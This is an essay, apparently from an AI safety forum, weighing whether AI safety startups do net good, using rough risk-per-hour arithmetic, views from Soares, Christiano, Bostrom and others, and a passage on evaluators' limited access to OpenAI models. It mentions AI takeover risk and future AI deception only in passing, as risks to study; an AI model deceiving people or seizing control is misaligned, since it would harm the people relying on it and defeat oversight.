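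METR and Transluce, both non-profits, also accepted narrow terms, so Apollo's acceptance of them isn't proof that its new investors had weakened it. METR had argued in October that evaluators should ideally have access comparable to an employee's, but it then agreed to a study that OpenAI itself described as less expansive than METR's proposal. Transluce can't publish its results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI told the broadcaster NPR that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Until a law or a binding agreement guarantees access, any evaluator that insists on better terms, for-profit or non-profit, risks getting no access.

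## Weighing earlier arrival against safety gained

In *What Makes an AI Startup “Net Positive” for Safety?*, Thibodeau asked whether a startup is still net negative if it slightly shortens timelines but directly addresses a core problem in aligning superintelligence. One participant gave a partial answer in a list of good and bad companies, which counted a company as harmful if it shortened timelines "without any other upside to compensate for that". On this view the answer depends on amounts, and one can compare them with an inequality. A startup is net positive if

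risk removed by its product > hours lost × risk added per hour

The hours lost are how many hours sooner advanced AI arrives because of the startup, which we can estimate with the rule for small sums. Each hour lost adds as much risk as an hour's delay would have removed. Suppose a year's delay would cut the chance of catastrophe by 2 percentage points. A year has 8,760 hours, so bringing advanced AI forward by one hour adds about 2.3 in a million to that chance.

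### An example with numbers

A startup that raises $40 million brings advanced AI forward by about 48 minutes, on the assumptions least favourable to it. That adds 1.8 in a million to the risk, so its product has to reduce the risk by more than that to do more good than harm.

A founder has to discount the benefit as heavily as the harm. Suppose the startup has a 1 in 10 chance of building a tool that works on dangerous AI. If it succeeds, there is a 1 in 5 chance the leading developer uses the tool when it matters, and a 1 in 2 chance that nobody else would have supplied something similar. If all this happens, the tool removes a hundredth of a 10% risk of catastrophe, or 0.1 percentage points. Multiplying these invented figures gives an expected cut in risk of 10 in a million. The startup passes, and would break even if it brought AI forward by 4.4 hours.

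The tool might also make AI easier to sell. If this permanently raises frontier developers' revenue by 0.1%, and their spending rises by the same share, advanced AI arrives almost 15 hours sooner. Few startups would raise revenue that much, since 0.1% of Anthropic's revenue alone was about $33 million a year in the first half of 2026. A small chance that the startup's method leads to a major capability advance can matter more. If there is a 1% chance that it brings advanced AI forward by three months, the expected loss is about 22 hours.

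| What the startup does | Hours lost | Risk added if a year's delay is worth 2 points | Risk added if it is worth 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises $40 million | 0.8 | 1.8 in a million | 0.2 in a million |
| Also raises developers' revenue by 0.1% | 16 | 36 in a million | 3.6 in a million |
| Also has a 1% chance of a three-month capability advance | 38 | 86 in a million | 8.6 in a million |

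If the startup's benefit is 10 in a million, it does more harm than good once it raises developers' revenue, unless a year's delay is worth much less than 2 points. If a delay is worth that little, the startup does more good than harm even after counting the chance of a capability advance.

The benefit and the harm also tend to rise together. If a tool raises every developer's revenue, every developer probably uses it, so adoption might be nearly certain rather than a 1 in 5 chance. The benefit would then be 50 in a million, which would outweigh the harm from the extra revenue but not the combined harm from that and the capability advance.

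Risk compensation can reduce the benefit. A commenter on *Notes on risk compensation* suggested that safety researchers should publicise how little their work has achieved, so that developers don't take more risks because of it. A company selling safety tools would find that hard to do.

### What a delay is worth

The usual argument for delay is that safety research and regulation need time to catch up. Nate Soares gave a strict version in *A note about differential technological development*, where he imagined that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. Many people could do 900 of those in parallel, in five-year pieces. The other 100 come in four pieces that each take 25 years, because the later ideas in each piece depend on the earlier ones. If AGI is 26 years away, bringing it forward by two years is fatal, even if researchers complete the other 900 person-years in exchange.

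Soares therefore rejects the common defence that a project advances alignment more than capabilities. His argument is a problem for safety companies, because testing and monitoring are mostly work that many people can do at once. But it depends on alignment needing a lot of theoretical work in which each step builds on the last. One reader objected that less rigorous methods might be good enough for AI around the human level, which could then help with the next stage.

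In Soares's example, losing one hour would do no harm because the research finishes a year early. But nobody knows when the research will finish or when advanced AI will arrive. If there is a 2% chance that the research will finish in the year after advanced AI arrives, delaying AI by a year prevents catastrophe in 2% of cases, and each hour or even minute of delay accounts for a small part of that.

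People's guesses about the harm from earlier arrival differ widely. One reader who asked Soares for numbers offered an estimate based on the time between understanding roughly how AGI will work and reaching strong superintelligence. The reader thought each doubling of that period might be worth 0.5 to 1% of the value of the future. If the period would otherwise last four years, an extra year is worth roughly 0.13 to 0.25 percentage points. Another reader expected people to build superintelligence before they understood it, so there would be no such period to lengthen.

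In a later forum debate, a researcher who put the risk of AI takeover at about 30% guessed that a well-timed two-year pause would cut it by a third to a half, or 5 to 7.5 percentage points per year of pause. The pause would start once AI could automate safety research, and developers would put perhaps 70% of their effort into safety instead of 7%. An opponent doubted that a one-year pause would help much, because researchers learn about safety from building new systems and watching people use them.

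How developers use the time can matter more than how much they have. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a developer that divides its computing power among serving customers, capability research and safety research. It assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe if the developer goes at full speed, an estimate taken from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the developer first puts all its computing power into safety research and accepts a delay of up to a year, the chance falls to 8%, a reduction of about 76 in a million per hour of delay. But a pause spent only serving customers does harm, because the developer learns nothing about safety and the models already in use stay dangerous for longer.

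A benefit of 10 in a million would justify bringing AI forward by about three days at the lowest of these positive values, but by only eight minutes at the highest. The highest value is too high for judging a startup, because the startup takes away ordinary hours, when Gan assumes developers use only 5% of their computing for safety research. The 2 points in the example are within the range of the guesses, but nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces risk.

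Delay also leads to deaths if advanced AI would save lives. Bostrom (2026) points out in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* that about 170,000 people die every day, and that superintelligence might cure most of what kills them. That is about 7,000 deaths an hour, compared with about 18,000 expected deaths from a 2.3-in-a-million risk to eight billion people. If superintelligence stopped all ordinary deaths at once, a year's delay would have to cut the chance of extinction by about 0.8 percentage points to save more lives than it lost.

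Bostrom considers only people alive today, and in most of the cases he models, the best delay is between zero and a few years. Anyone who also counts future generations has a much stronger reason to wait. Bostrom favours moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. On this view, a startup that slightly speeds up progress to AGI does little harm, as long as developers still pause afterwards.

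### Overhang

Christiano gave a different reason to discount lost time, arguing that delay can create an overhang, which is room for fast progress that builds up during the delay and is quickly used up afterward. If developers leave an obvious method unused, people underestimate AI for longer, and then capabilities and spending jump when somebody tries it. He thought it much better for the first transformative systems to cost $10 billion to train than $1 billion, because a developer that is already spending heavily has less room for a sudden increase.

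He also thought that most useful safety work would happen close to the arrival of dangerous systems, when researchers can study real examples of deception and more people take the risk seriously. He estimated that most of the safety community's early work was at least ten times less valuable than work done near the end. In his example, AI looks a year more advanced today, but its final arrival comes only half a year sooner, because building chips, training staff and developing products still take time. The world loses a year now and gets half a year back later, so it breaks even if later time is twice as valuable.

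The hours in the inequality measure changes in the arrival date of advanced AI, so they already include any time regained later. But the inequality weights every hour equally, so it overstates the harm if a startup shortens the early period and lengthens the final period before arrival.

Critics answered that removing an overhang is hard to distinguish from advancing capabilities. A new method may attract money and lead to further discoveries, in which case progress doesn't slow down afterwards. One researcher described preliminary work on past technologies, in which large advances didn't seem to affect the later rate of progress. The data were limited, but if AI follows the same pattern, slower progress later would make up for little of the lost time.

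Christiano applied the argument mainly to the past. He thought faster progress had probably been good until around GPT-3, but by 2023 he thought it was probably bad, though less bad than it looked. His reasoning is even less reassuring for a company founded in 2026. Developers now try promising methods quickly and spend hundreds of billions of dollars, so a startup that held back would leave little room for faster progress later. And if advanced AI is only a few years away, the present is part of the late period that he considered most valuable.

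### What hours leave out

Habryka's worry that new competitors make regulation harder doesn't fit into a count of hours. Another developer means one more company that can lobby against a rule, refuse to join an agreement or give its rivals a reason not to slow down. The inequality needs another term:

risk removed > hours lost × risk added per hour + risk added in other ways

The new term can be large even when the startup is small. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the startup becomes a frontier developer or leads somebody else to found one, and that one more such developer raises the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. That adds 10 in a million to the risk, which cancels the whole benefit in the example. The chance is probably far below 1% for a company that sells monitors, but it may be higher for one whose staff know how to train large models and whose investors want a bigger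 market.

### Who has to prove their case

With estimates this uncertain, conclusions depend heavily on people's starting assumptions. The participant in Thibodeau's discussion who thought the median "net positive" idea was harmful would want strong evidence before anyone founded a company. This view has some support, because one person who approves of a bad idea can found a company even if everyone else who considered it rejected it. If ten careful people consider the same bad idea, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly approving it, there is a 65% chance that at least one of them does.

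Founders may also lower their standards over time. *Dual-useness is a ratio* warns that people who join OpenAI to work on alignment often look for a project that helps safety much more than capabilities, fail to find one, and settle for something just good enough to defend to their friends. Other critics argue that people will find arguments for capabilities work more easily because it brings money and prestige, so everyone should examine those arguments more strictly. One safety researcher replied that this account of the incentives didn't match their experience at two research organisations, and objected to people demanding a higher burden of proof without first showing that the work was harmful.

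Lysander Mawby says that, by some estimates, capabilities work gets about 250 times as much funding as safety work. He thinks this makes it less important to avoid every project that might do slight harm, and more important to find projects that could do a great deal of good.

Christiano's comparison of the two also favours safety work. He guessed that safety researchers are at most 10% of AI researchers, that each speeds up capabilities a tenth as much as a capabilities researcher does, and that a month of faster capabilities is ten times as bad as a month of safety progress is good. Multiplied together, these guesses make the harm 10% of the benefit. If safety researchers sped up capabilities as much as everyone else, the harm would equal the benefit. He thought many people in the safety community believed something like that, or worse, and considered this the main disagreement.

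At his exchange rate of ten to one, the 48 minutes lost because of the $40 million startup offset eight hours of safety progress. The benefit is much larger if a tenth of the startup's money pays for safety research of average quality. One commenter put yearly spending on AI safety at under $200 million, so that research would add 2%, or about a week of the field's work. But if the startup also raises developers' revenue by 0.1%, the harm grows to six and a half days of safety progress, which cancels nearly all of the benefit. If the field spends more than the commenter estimated, the startup adds less than a week, and the harm could exceed the benefit.

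Low safety funding is therefore a good reason to accept the harm from fundraising, but not to ignore what the product does. A founder who wants to sell monitors to hospitals shouldn't have to prove much, but one who wants to sell training methods to frontier developers should, because a mistake could do nearly fifty times as much harm in the example.

### When safety research is the harm

Some critics doubt that technical safety work has any benefit to weigh against earlier arrival. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, argues that researchers at frontier developers can't keep up with the growing complexity of the models, and that their methods help turn those models into products. Their findings about dangerous capabilities may also give colleagues ideas. 80,000 Hours, which advertises such jobs, disagreed, saying this research could be the best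 career step for some people.

In a reply to commenters, Remmelt welcomed work that narrows what an AI system is for and who may use it, as engineers do with other machines. A product that confines an agent to a few permitted actions comes closer to this standard than one that tries to make a general model safe for every use.

*Technical AI safety research plausibly increases p doom* (p doom is the probability of an AI catastrophe) argues that, without regulation, competition favors reckless developers. Careful developers adopt new safeguards and slow down, while reckless ones ignore them, attract more investment, use their better models to speed up research, and take the lead. The post recommends moving money into policy work, but concedes that its weakest premise may be that safety slows developers down.

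A commercial product could avoid this problem if it made safety cheaper. A careful developer that replaced a slow manual review with a good automated monitor would fall less far behind, and a reckless one might buy the monitor to prevent expensive accidents. The problem applies more to a test that delays a release by a month and that only careful developers agree to run.

In *Safety isn't safety without a social model*, Andrew Critch also argues that technical advances in safety sometimes make humanity less safe, but he rejects the idea of a simple trade-off between safety and timelines. He was glad that OpenAI released GPT-4 quickly, because it helped the public come to terms with AI. He thinks AI arriving an hour earlier doesn't do a fixed amount of harm, since the effect of an earlier release depends on how people respond to it.

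### One company and hundreds

A founder can ask what one company would change, but people who set a norm have to ask what would happen if everyone followed it. Some arguments that work for a founder therefore fail for a norm, such as "somebody else would build it anyway." A norm could stop both founders if the other one is also safety-minded and reasons the same way, but a company that has never heard of the norm will build the product regardless.

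Suppose 200 startups each raise $40 million. 160 of them add risk only through their funding, while the other 40 also add risk by raising developers' revenue by 0.1%. Because their products overlap, each startup removes only 5 in a million of the risk instead of 10. All 200 together remove 1,000 in a million and add about 1,700, so a norm against all of them would be better than no norm. But the 160 alone remove 800 and add about 300, so a norm that stopped only the other 40 would be best, even if it missed a few of them.

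Such a norm requires people to recognise the harmful companies in advance, and founders have a strong incentive to describe theirs as one of the 160. Some people prefer a simple rule for this reason. One reader of Soares's note wrote that the community can't really collaborate on anything unless it adopts a norm against advancing capabilities. A simple rule is easier to enforce, but it excludes good work. Christiano estimated that avoiding 30% of possible safety topics would be at least two to four times as bad as doing 30% less safety work, partly because everyone would crowd into the remaining topics.
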